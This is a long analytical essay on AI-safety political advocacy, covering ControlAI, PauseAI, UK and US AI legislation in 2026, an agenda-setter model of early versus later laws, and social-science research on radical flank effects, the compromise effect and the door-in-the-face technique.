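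The letter to Burnham is the best evidence for Alfour's view. It made a drastic, specific demand, and dozens of politicians from several parties signed it, though binding law has been harder to get.

| Demand | When made | Government position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Campaign statement, 2024 onward | No dedicated AI law until it has sought an international agreement |
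| Emergency power to shut down AI systems | Amendment, March 2026 | Proposed its own, different powers to inspect and test models |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill, September 2026 | Opposed |
| International agreement | Letter, September 2026 | Plans to seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 |

Britain is putting international agreement on AI regulation first, Business Quarter reported on December 2 (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The closest thing to a binding rule is a clause on inspection and testing that the government proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's hostile account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. It would cover a developer whose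 model an energy company or data center relies on, which is narrower than regulating the most powerful systems as such. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the details would have to wait for secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed access to models and the "power to stop" among ten gaps in British rules.

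ControlAI may have helped bring about the clause, since its supporters had tried to amend the same bill seven months earlier. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes other pressures that autumn. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The government might have wanted testing powers because of those events, even if no one had campaigned for them.

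### Safety washing

Alfour's theory comes close to the critics' charge of *safety washing*, or presenting something as a contribution to safety when it mainly protects a reputation or wards off stronger rules. People make this charge easily, but it is hard to prove about a whole field. To prove it in a particular case, a critic needs to show what the supposed safety measure changed and whether anyone used it to resist a stronger one.

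Alfour's targets include organizations that test AI models. Yet Lake's speech on superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which does this kind of testing, so in that case the campaign drew its evidence from the respectable work. Alfour has a better complaint about testers who fear extinction but leave it out of their reports, but it concerns their candor, and supporting it requires evidence of what they believe.

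ControlAI has faced a similar charge itself. Another reader said that its former campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated their harm, and that it had probably done so to slow AI down. The reader was guessing at ControlAI's motives, as Alfour often guesses at other people's. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone.

A stronger case involves the British government. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quotes a lawyer who said Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but a developer that buys licenses may train any model it likes. Narayan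 was therefore arguing against a new law by citing a ban that didn't exist, whether or not he believed it did. Within weeks he had shifted somewhat. In a written statement to the Commons on October 12, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he said the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, and the government proposed its testing clause a week later.

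## Two other views, and the points on which all four part

Levin and Soares disagree about what campaigners should say to lawmakers, but both think it matters a great deal. Some people think a movement needs both kinds of campaigner, so it shouldn't choose between them. Others think neither kind has much influence compared with what AI systems do and what insiders disclose about them.

### Radicals and moderates as a pair

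On the *paired-flanks view*, radicals and moderates do different jobs and need each other. PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups that wants an international treaty to pause advanced AI, argued for this view at length in 2026. One of its main examples was a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she couldn't act without public support. Better briefing would not have solved her problem. PauseAI wants to build that support, and it leaves most of the drafting and briefing to policy organizations such as ControlAI and MIRI.

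The scheme comes from Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist. He thought a lasting movement needs citizens who make its concern respectable, organizers who build support, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the subject onto the agenda. PauseAI counts itself among the organizers. It pursues radical goals with mild tactics and forbids its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

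The same article gives a British example of the pairing. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked it. But the research group Social Change Lab credits the blockades with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Insulate Britain itself said its direct action had failed. A positive radical flank effect could look like failure to the radicals, though a single case can't show that the moderates would have lost without them.

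The pairing can work only if a lawmaker can turn the radicals away and still deal with the moderates, so the two shouldn't share staff or funds. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could achieve this visible separation. PauseAI and PauseAI US, for example, are separate organizations with different leaders, but few voters will look past the shared name. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had purportedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of another group, Stop AI. PauseAI still put out a statement condemning violence, as did Stop AI.

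PauseAI also wants the different groups to coordinate so that each keeps to its own role. This is in tension with the need for separation, because groups that plan together are harder to tell apart.

A pause movement also risks capture. It might win a treaty, and AI companies might then obtain an exemption for "safety research" and carry on while the treaty shuts out their rivals. PauseAI tries to control its own chapters with a charter and a revocable license to use its name. Neither would stop a legislator from using public anger about AI for some other purpose.

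### The resignation that Congress noticed

On the *events view*, AI progress, accidents and whistleblowers move opinion, and how campaigners position themselves makes little difference. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, made AI a political subject almost at once, after people worried about extinction had spent years choosing their words carefully. Someone who holds this view can still think preparation is useful. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that gradual coalition-building probably won't be enough, and that advocates should have plans ready for a sudden shift in the Overton window, most likely after an AI disaster.

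Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best recent test. Coxon had been a researcher at Anthropic for four months and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, which is close to Soares's complaint about policy advocates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

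The post drew 142 million views in about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). More senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the post with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million in 48 hours. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

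Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. Public opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of Americans in one survey were worried about electricity rates. He also considers an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous reach is no evidence that he was right.

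His message also differed somewhat from the earlier ones. Current colleagues publicly confirmed it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. Soares could also cite the episode in support of his own view, since the "event" was a blunt statement about extinction.

Politicians in Washington responded quickly. Ted Cruz, whom Soares had quoted complaining of "artificial roadblocks", called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action. But the Republican leaders who controlled the schedule showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and the Speaker planned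 to spend some of that time on a narrow bill on data centers. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, as Levin would have expected.

Several of the proposals that members now promoted were older than the post. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already preparing one to pause advanced AI. The day after the resignation, the progressive news site Common Dreams published a poll in which 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported the pause bill. Pollsters had probably done most or all of the interviews before anyone read Coxon's post. If so, the public already leaned that way, and the post made politicians pay more attention. No law had yet changed, but the post also brought Coxon an invitation to testify in October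 before the New York City Council, which was weighing a package of AI bills, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported.

### Where the four views part

People who hold the four views disagree on five points:

- whether radicals help moderates
- whether extreme proposals widen what politicians can accept
- who decides which positions count as extreme
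- whether a partial win leads to more or closes the matter
- how much time is left

Levin and Leicht think radicals usually hurt the moderates beside them. PauseAI thinks radicals help if people can tell the groups apart. This effect on moderates is separate from whether an extreme proposal itself becomes more acceptable. Sanders's bill could take votes away from moderate groups in 2026 and still make a pause a respectable idea by 2030. It could also help the moderates this year by making a kill switch look mild, even if the bill itself never gains support.

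Anyone can try to define which positions count as extreme. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez described their data center moratorium as "a reasonable pause". Levin would have campaigners accept lawmakers' current sense of the extremes and work within it. Soares and Alfour think campaigners help create that sense whenever they leave out extinction, while PauseAI would have radicals deliberately define one extreme. On the events view, nobody controls lawmakers' sense of the extremes for long.

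### When an early law costs a later one

The disagreement over partial wins depends on what a lawmaker will accept once a weak law is in force. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled a similar choice in local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters either approve it or get a fallback budget set by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible, and has more power to do so when the fallback is worse for voters. If the fallback is zero, people who would prefer a modest budget will vote for a lavish one to keep the schools open, but they can reject it if the fallback is close to what they want.

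The same reasoning applies to AI law. Take the earlier scale from 0, no rules, to 10, a pause, and a pivotal legislator who again votes for whichever option is closer to what she wants. Call the status quo *q* and her ideal law *m*. If the status quo is too lax for her by *m* − *q*, she will accept a bill that is too strict by the same amount:

strictest bill that passes = *m* + (*m* − *q*) = 2*m* − *q*

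Any answer above 10 counts as 10. Suppose there is no law and her ideal is 4. If an ally of the safety campaigners decides which bill gets a vote, that ally can pass one at 8, twice as strict as she would like, because her only alternative is no law.

If a cautious committee chair had passed a moderate law at 3 before the ally took over, the pivotal legislator would already be nearly content. The strictest bill she would then accept is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, which is 3 points less strict than she would have accepted without the early law.

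An early law of strictness *p* can make up for this only by raising her ideal, *m*, by at least (*p* − *q*)/2, where *q* is the strictness of the status quo before it. Here that is 1.5, which would bring her ideal to 5.5 and the strictest bill she would accept back to 8. Levin's ratchet depends on a change of this kind. Soares fears the reverse, that lawmakers will infer from a mild law that the danger is mild. If her ideal fell to 3, she would accept nothing stricter than the law she already had.

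| What happens to the legislator's ideal | Strictest bill with no early law | Strictest bill after an early law at 3 | Cost of the early law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Early law raises it from 4 to 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Early law lowers it from 4 to 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Events raise it to 6 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Events raise it to 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At 7, the formula gives 14 without the early law and 11 with it. Both are above the top of the scale, so the early law does not change the result. Anyone who expects a large enough shock can take small wins now without worrying about their effect on the later vote.

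The result reverses if opponents of regulation control what comes to a vote. With no law in force, they hold no vote, and strictness stays at 0 even if events have raised the legislator's ideal to 7. This resembles the House in September 2026, when many members wanted a vote that their leaders had no plans to hold. If a law at 3 is already in force and her ideal is 4, the opponents can't weaken it, because she would reject anything lower. The early law now gains the campaigners 3 points of strictness instead of losing them 3.

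A law that goes well beyond what she wants is also easier to undo. If campaigners pass one at 8 and opponents later take control of the agenda, she will accept any replacement down to 0, which is as far below her ideal as 8 is above it. The opponents could then repeal the law entirely, but they couldn't weaken one at 3 or 4.

The early law also does some good while everyone waits. Suppose the ally takes control after four years and the stricter law then stands for six. Multiplying strictness by years gives 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42 with the early law and 8 × 6 = 48 without it, so waiting comes out slightly ahead. But if there is only an even chance that the ally ever takes control, and the rules otherwise stay as they are, the early law averages 36 and waiting averages 24. (This sum treats two years at strictness 4 as equal to one year at 8. Someone who thinks only a law at 8 would prevent a catastrophe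 will not accept that.)

Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves out repeated votes, vote trading and uncertainty, so applying it to a sequence of AI laws goes beyond what it was built to cover. The model's central idea has some support from Oregon, where school districts had often faced a fallback budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 the state guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

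Repeated votes could change the answer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, each designed for the status quo left by the last vote. If policy has enough dimensions, the setter gets her favorite outcome whatever law she started from, so an early law would not constrain her. AI policy has many dimensions, including testing, liability and whether state laws survive. But Congress passes few bills of any kind, and a campaign that waits years for one vote is closer to the take-it-or-leave-it case.

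### How much time is left

All these calculations depend on a later vote coming in time to matter. The leader of PauseAI's British branch takes hope from the campaign against slavery, but Transformer pointed out how slow it was. The act banning the slave trade came twenty years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and full abolition took about three more decades.

Forecasts for AI are much shorter. Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026) contrasted two of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "a few thousand days" until superintelligence, which points to roughly 2032, while Amodei had told the White House to expect "powerful AI" as early as late 2026. For such a short deadline, Levin advised gambling on a policy that would work. But the model suggests that if no later vote will come in time, an early law can't spoil it, so campaigners should take whatever protection they can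 get now. Which advice is better depends on whether a weak law offers any real protection, and people who expect AI soon disagree about that as much as everybody else.

### What the histories should show

The record of tobacco, climate, biotechnology and AI policy should look different depending on who is right.

| View | What its holders should expect to find | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
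| Modest requests move policy | Small laws that legislators later strengthen, using the offices and powers those laws created | Small laws that stay small, or that opponents cite as a reason to do no more |
| The middle blurs disagreements | Sponsors who give up demands before anyone makes them, followed by years without a stronger law | Strong laws that grew out of mild ones whose backers had kept quiet about their larger aims |
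| Radicals and moderates succeed as a pair | Moderates who win more while a clearly separate radical group is active | Equal gains without radicals, or moderates who lose access because of them |
| Events move policy | Laws that follow soon after disasters and disclosures, whatever campaigners had been saying | Similar shocks that lead to very different laws where the campaigns differed |

Many histories will fit more than one row. If a disaster, a radical campaign and a modest bill all fall in the same year, at least three of the four camps can cite the resulting law as support. The most useful cases lack one of these three, such as a strict law passed without a disaster, or a disaster that produced no law because nobody had a bill ready.

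## Do radicals make moderates more popular?

PauseAI's case for pairing radicals with moderates rests on the claim that radicals make moderates more popular, which sociologists have debated for forty years. In 1984 Herbert Haines tested it by examining outside donations to moderate civil rights groups. If Black radicals had turned white Americans against the movement, as many people believed, those donations should have fallen as the radicals grew more prominent.

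Haines found that outside donors gave more to moderate groups. His 1988 book on the same subject covers seven civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists them in Haines's order, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) is second, and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference is fifth, toward the radical end. The moderates' income from outside sources generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups' income fell after 1965.

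According to Morgan, 46 percent of the outside income was either missing from the accounts or Haines's own estimate. Haines also credited militants such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with frightening the government into passing laws the NAACP had long wanted, including the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But he analyzed no income figures for either group, and the Panthers formed only in 1966, after those laws had passed. Donors may also have given more because civil rights was in the news, without comparing one group with another.

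### What the money was for

A group can also raise more money without getting closer to its original goals. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis 2019) describes how this happened to the NAACP a generation before the period Haines studied. In the early 1920s, the NAACP's main cause was protecting Black Americans from lynching and mob violence. Its anti-lynching bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. In 1923 it won a Supreme Court ruling that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. But it was short of money, and wealthy donors thought it too radical.

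The exception was the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation that preferred to support labor and education. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader on the Fund's board, advised it in 1924 to put the campaign against lynching first, and listed aid for Black schools last among his five recommendations. In 1929 the board stopped taking applications and began to design its own projects. The next year it voted 6 to 5 to pledge $100,000 for NAACP lawsuits over schools, segregated trains, juries and housing. The plan included no campaign against racial violence. Walter White of the NAACP, who drafted a version to suit the Fund, sent it in remarking, "I have no pride of authorship about it." The Depression then shrank the Fund's assets, and only the school part of the plan survived.

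Francis read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence took up more of the board's attention than education, labor or voting every year through 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. The lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Francis thinks the ruling would never have happened without the Fund. The money did a great deal of good, but for a different demand. A ledger of the NAACP's 1922 demands would list federal protection from lynching as dropped.

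Francis calls this "movement capture", though the Fund's directors were radicals themselves and thought their plan revolutionary. Johnson also sat on the committee that proposed it, so the NAACP had some say. Still, we can't tell from Haines's income figures whether the moderates who received more money kept asking for the same things.

### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Financial records can't show what donors would have done if there had been no radicals. An experiment can get closer by randomly choosing who hears about radicals. Simpson and colleagues ran two such experiments with 2,772 people in total.

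In the first, 1,116 people read about one of four versions of an animal rights group, and then about a second group that was the same for everyone. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the human use of animal products. It either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks. The second group held peaceful demonstrations to make people aware of cruelty to farm animals.

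The second experiment used the same design for climate change, with 1,656 people. One group's goals and tactics varied. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The other group always lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

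Radical tactics slightly increased support for moderate groups. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among the rest. In the climate experiment, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Each gap is about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the variation between people.

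Simpson and colleagues explain the gap by a *contrast effect*, in which a chanting crowd seems less radical to someone who has just read about entrails on a truck. People who had read about radical tactics rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, felt more in common with the moderates, and supported them more. The rival possibility is *assimilation*, or guilt by association, in which distaste for the radicals spreads to the moderates. The climate experiment showed some sign of this too. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants' belief that other people approved of the moderates, and once the researchers accounted for this, the radicals' remaining effect was negative. The researchers measured these perceptions but didn't manipulate them, so some people may have felt close to the moderates because they already supported them.

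A radical agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. It made people identify with the moderates slightly more in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment.

| The other group's tactics and agenda | Support for animal rights moderates (out of 7) | Support for climate moderates (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Mild tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
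| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The reason tactics matter more is uncertain. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts a group's actions more than its stated goals, because a mission statement is partly advertising.

The researchers acknowledge that their set-up favored a contrast between the two groups. People read about them within minutes of each other, and nobody tried to convince them that the groups were really one, as a movement's real opponents do. Party allegiance made no difference to the result, which is mildly surprising, because one might expect Republicans to lump all climate activists together.

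### A week on the M25

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent five days blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after, with Friends of the Earth as the moderate group. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second.

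Support for Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to view Friends of the Earth more favorably than before. Support for climate policies also rose, but the rise was not linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. If anything, the link was slightly negative, though that could easily be chance.

Social Change Lab attributes most of the rise in policy support to COP27, the United Nations climate summit held during the same two weeks. It argues that the summit can't explain the link between Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, because a general surge of interest in the climate should have raised support for policies too. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and someone who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about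 both organizations. The questionnaire also presented the two side by side, which may have created some of the measured contrast.

The survey also showed signs of polarization. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they felt little connection with Friends of the Earth, and more if they already felt close to Friends of the Earth. The pattern was weaker when the researchers looked only at changes over the two weeks, and they were unsure how much to trust it.

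### Later experiments disagree

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two more experiments, which used invented newspaper articles about a peaceful group and a violent one. In the first, 485 people in Britain read about protests against a university that was cutting sustainable food from its catering. Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when the other group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the other group harassed people and injured a guard. Relative to how much people's answers varied, this effect is about three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. But nearly all the participants already sympathized with environmental causes.

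In the second experiment, with 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking, the peaceful group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, but the violent group scored lower beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). Contrast seems to have had an effect in both experiments, but in the American one it mostly made the radicals look worse. Dasch and colleagues varied only the methods of protest, so neither experiment tests the effect of a radical agenda.

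It is well established that extreme tactics hurt the people who use them. In all six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), these tactics reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its cause. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the experiments with Simpson, so the same researchers have reported both the harm to radicals and the benefit to moderates. Researchers disagree about whether extreme tactics help or hurt anyone besides the people who use them.

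More recent experiments also address this question. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 people in France read about a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade, damage to infrastructure, or none of these. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens showed 1,698 people in Germany a report of a climate protest either in a Berlin park or on the street next to it. In one version of the street protest, drivers attacked the protesters. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) summarizes Clara Vandeweerdt's experiments with news reports of a motorway blockade in Denmark and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on work by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, who tested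 how 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain responded to a peaceful rally or to a blockade and spray paint.

| Research | The radicals themselves | A moderate group | The policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lost support | No gain | Less support for climate policies such as a carbon tax |
| Joly and colleagues | Approval of the protest fell from 8.0 to 5.9 out of 11 | No change for Fridays for Future | No change in support for the protesters' demands |
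| Vandeweerdt | Not covered | Not covered | More people named climate as a major issue, but fewer backed the specific demand |
| Nylund and colleagues | Lost support | Not covered | More concern about climate and more intention to act |

The French result is the hardest to reconcile with a general flank effect. If the researchers divided people evenly, each version had about 1,600 readers, easily enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. The German sample was smaller, so that study could have missed a gain of that size. The sample was also two-thirds male and further left than the country as a whole, although the results held among conservative voters and people who drive regularly.

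The findings on policy conflict less than they seem to. Vandeweerdt asked about the protesters' specific demand. In the Danish case, activists had blocked a road to stop new motorways, and people who read about it became more supportive of building them. Their general concern about the climate stayed the same, but they were more likely to name it among the country's most important problems. A campaign can therefore draw attention to its subject while reducing support for its demand. The French experiment is less encouraging, because support fell even for policies as broad as a carbon tax, and it fell further the more extreme the protest was.

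Some protests probably do nothing but harm. Even Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication sympathetic to disruptive protest, said that Extinction Rebellion had damaged its own goals by stopping trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class part of Britain. Videos showed passengers dragging activists off the trains.

### Whether movements win

More favorable survey answers matter to a campaign only if they eventually help to change something. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) looked directly at success in 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Of the 48 campaigns that had an armed group operating alongside them, 22 succeeded (46 percent), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60 percent).

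A difference of that size could be chance, and it stayed uncertain when Chenoweth and Schock accounted for factors such as population and how democratic the country was. They found no sign that armed groups helped. Campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, and larger campaigns won more often. Violence may have kept people at home, or low turnout may have led some supporters to take up arms. In four cases they examined closely, low turnout had not caused the fighting, which began either before the nonviolent campaign or after the crowds had gathered.

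These campaigns tried to bring down governments, often dictatorships, and the armed groups alongside them killed people, so they are very different from a dispute over safety testing. Chenoweth and Schock describe an older study that is closer to ordinary politics. William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that a less militant group was no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was pursuing the same interests.

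Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, come closest to measuring a change in policy. They used data on 292 national Black organizations from 1955 to 1988 to calculate, for each year, the chance that two organizations picked at random would have different main goals, or different main tactics. They then compared this measure of diversity with the next year's budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights.

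The budget was larger when tactics were more varied. When goals were more varied, there were more protests but the budget was no larger. Olzak and Ryo suggest that members join an organization for its goals, while officials respond to what organizations do. This fits the experiments of Simpson and colleagues, in which tactics also mattered more than agenda. The support is thin, though. The analysis rests on about thirty yearly figures, and one agency's budget is a narrow measure of success. Variety also isn't the same as radicalism, since a movement becomes more varied when some of its groups take up lobbying.

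### Where AI's radicals fit

The best-known radicals in AI politics, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, have radical agendas but use mild tactics. The radical flank effect became famous because of the finding that disruptive or violent tactics make moderates look better, and that finding doesn't directly apply to groups with mild tactics.

The closest match in the experiments is the group with a radical agenda and mild tactics. Moderates scored 5.12 and 70.2 alongside that group, compared with 4.90 and 68.4 alongside a fully moderate one. Both differences are in the direction PauseAI would hope for, and the one for animal rights is nearly as large as the average effect of radical tactics. But each comparison uses only about half of the participants, and the overall tests showed no reliable effect. Radical demands may help moderates a little or not at all.

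The same numbers are a problem for Levin and Leicht, because they show no sign that a radical agenda harms the moderates. It did harm the radicals themselves. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the radical group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused. So Levin may be right that an extreme demand makes its own backers unpopular, but wrong that it makes moderates unpopular too. But his evidence came from people in Washington, who may judge AI safety groups quite differently from survey participants with no stake in the matter.

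Studies of single movements give radical agendas more credit than the experiments do. Chenoweth and Schock cite research crediting lesbian and socialist feminists with strengthening the bargaining position of the mainstream National Organization for Women. According to other research they cite, American employers and politicians began to negotiate over the eight-hour day only after socialist unions had organized. Dasch and colleagues mention similar work on a radical campaign against fossil fuels, which changed how the media framed the climate debate. In these cases the moderates gained with negotiators or the press, and a survey of the public could miss those gains. But scholars tend to choose movements where something interesting happened, so they are less likely to study one whose radicals made no difference.

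The public can also confuse a group's agenda with its tactics. Yudkowsky's remark about bombing data centers concerned what governments should be prepared to do to enforce a treaty, so it was part of his agenda. But to someone who hears only the phrase "bombing datacenters", it sounds like something activists plan to do. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that people who know little about one group in a movement may guess its tactics or agenda from another group's. If that happens with AI, people who think one group is violent could assume that a peaceful group is violent too.

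A contrast also works only if people can tell the groups apart. By the end of the M25 protests, 92 percent of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was already well known. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements like this one, where radicals and moderates clearly differ. A voter who has heard of only one AI safety group has nothing to compare it with, which supports Leicht's doubt that the public would tell the groups apart.

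Moderates can publicly distance themselves from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderates gained access to politicians this way. AI protest groups have done something similar by condemning violence, including after the attack on Sam Altman in 2026. But a pause group that disowns an attacker does nothing to distinguish a think tank from the pause group.

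If AI activists turned to blockades, Vandeweerdt's results suggest that what they demanded would matter a good deal. Suppose they blocked the entrance to an AI company and demanded that it publish its safety plans. More people might name AI as an important problem, and a moderate group might look more reasonable by comparison. But support for publishing safety plans could fall. If the moderates also wanted the plans published, they could become more popular but less likely to get what they wanted.

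## Do extreme proposals widen what people will accept?

Campaigners who talk about shifting the Overton window usually mean that an extreme proposal makes a milder one easier to accept. This could be true even if radical groups don't make moderate groups more popular. Simpson and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a radical agenda, but they measured support for groups, not for policies.

Suppose a legislator is unsure about mandatory safety tests for frontier models, and a campaigner asks her to ban the models. The request could make her more likely to support the tests in three ways. The tests might seem like a safe compromise between a ban and no rules. She might feel she owes the campaigner something after refusing the ban. Or she might start to see the tests as more centrist than she had thought. Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly on students and survey participants.

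### The option in the middle

An option often gains support when it becomes the middle one on a list. Psychologists call this the *compromise effect*. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 business students to make a series of imaginary choices. In one, some students chose between an apartment 11 miles away with a condition score of 90 and one 6 miles away with a score of 75. Half chose the nearer one. Other students also read about an apartment 1 mile away with a score of 60, but they couldn't choose it. This made the 6-mile apartment the middle option, and 66 percent chose it.

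| Option | Share when at one end of the list | Share when in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator with 16 functions | 26% | 48% |
| $299 television | 23% | 48% |
| $350 television | 43% | 51% |
| 12-hour battery | 40% | 66% |
| Mouthwash that is better for breath than for germs | 36% | 38% |

Across the 11 options Simonson tested, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Nine of the 11 gains were statistically significant.

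The apartment result is the most relevant to politics, because a ban with no chance of passing is also listed but unavailable. If people can actually choose the extreme option, it may take support from the middle one, because some people who would have backed safety tests may prefer the ban.

Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide what matters most to them pick the option that is easiest to justify. Legislators constantly have to justify their votes, so the effect might be stronger among them, but the evidence that having to justify a choice strengthens the effect is mixed. In a pilot with 147 students, the effect was stronger among those who expected classmates to evaluate their choices. In the main experiment, the difference was only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance.

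The explanation also implies that the effect should be weaker among people who already know what they want, such as a senator who has campaigned on AI for two years. The effect also may not occur outside such simple problems, since legislators don't choose between bills with numerical scores for safety and innovation. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) raises this doubt about the related *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it joins the list. It counts only five studies that produced that effect without highly stylized choices.

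### Asking for more first

In 1975, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. They first asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention center every week for two years. These students refused, but then agreed to the zoo trip much more often than students who had been asked only about the zoo. Cialdini called this the *door-in-the-face* technique and explained it by reciprocity. The person asking seems to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one too.

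Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. The original had 72 participants and the replication had 410, according to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. Some of the German participants first heard a different small request instead of a large one, and they agreed to the zoo trip less often than people who had turned down the large request. So the effect depends on the second request looking like a retreat from the first, not just on hearing two requests.

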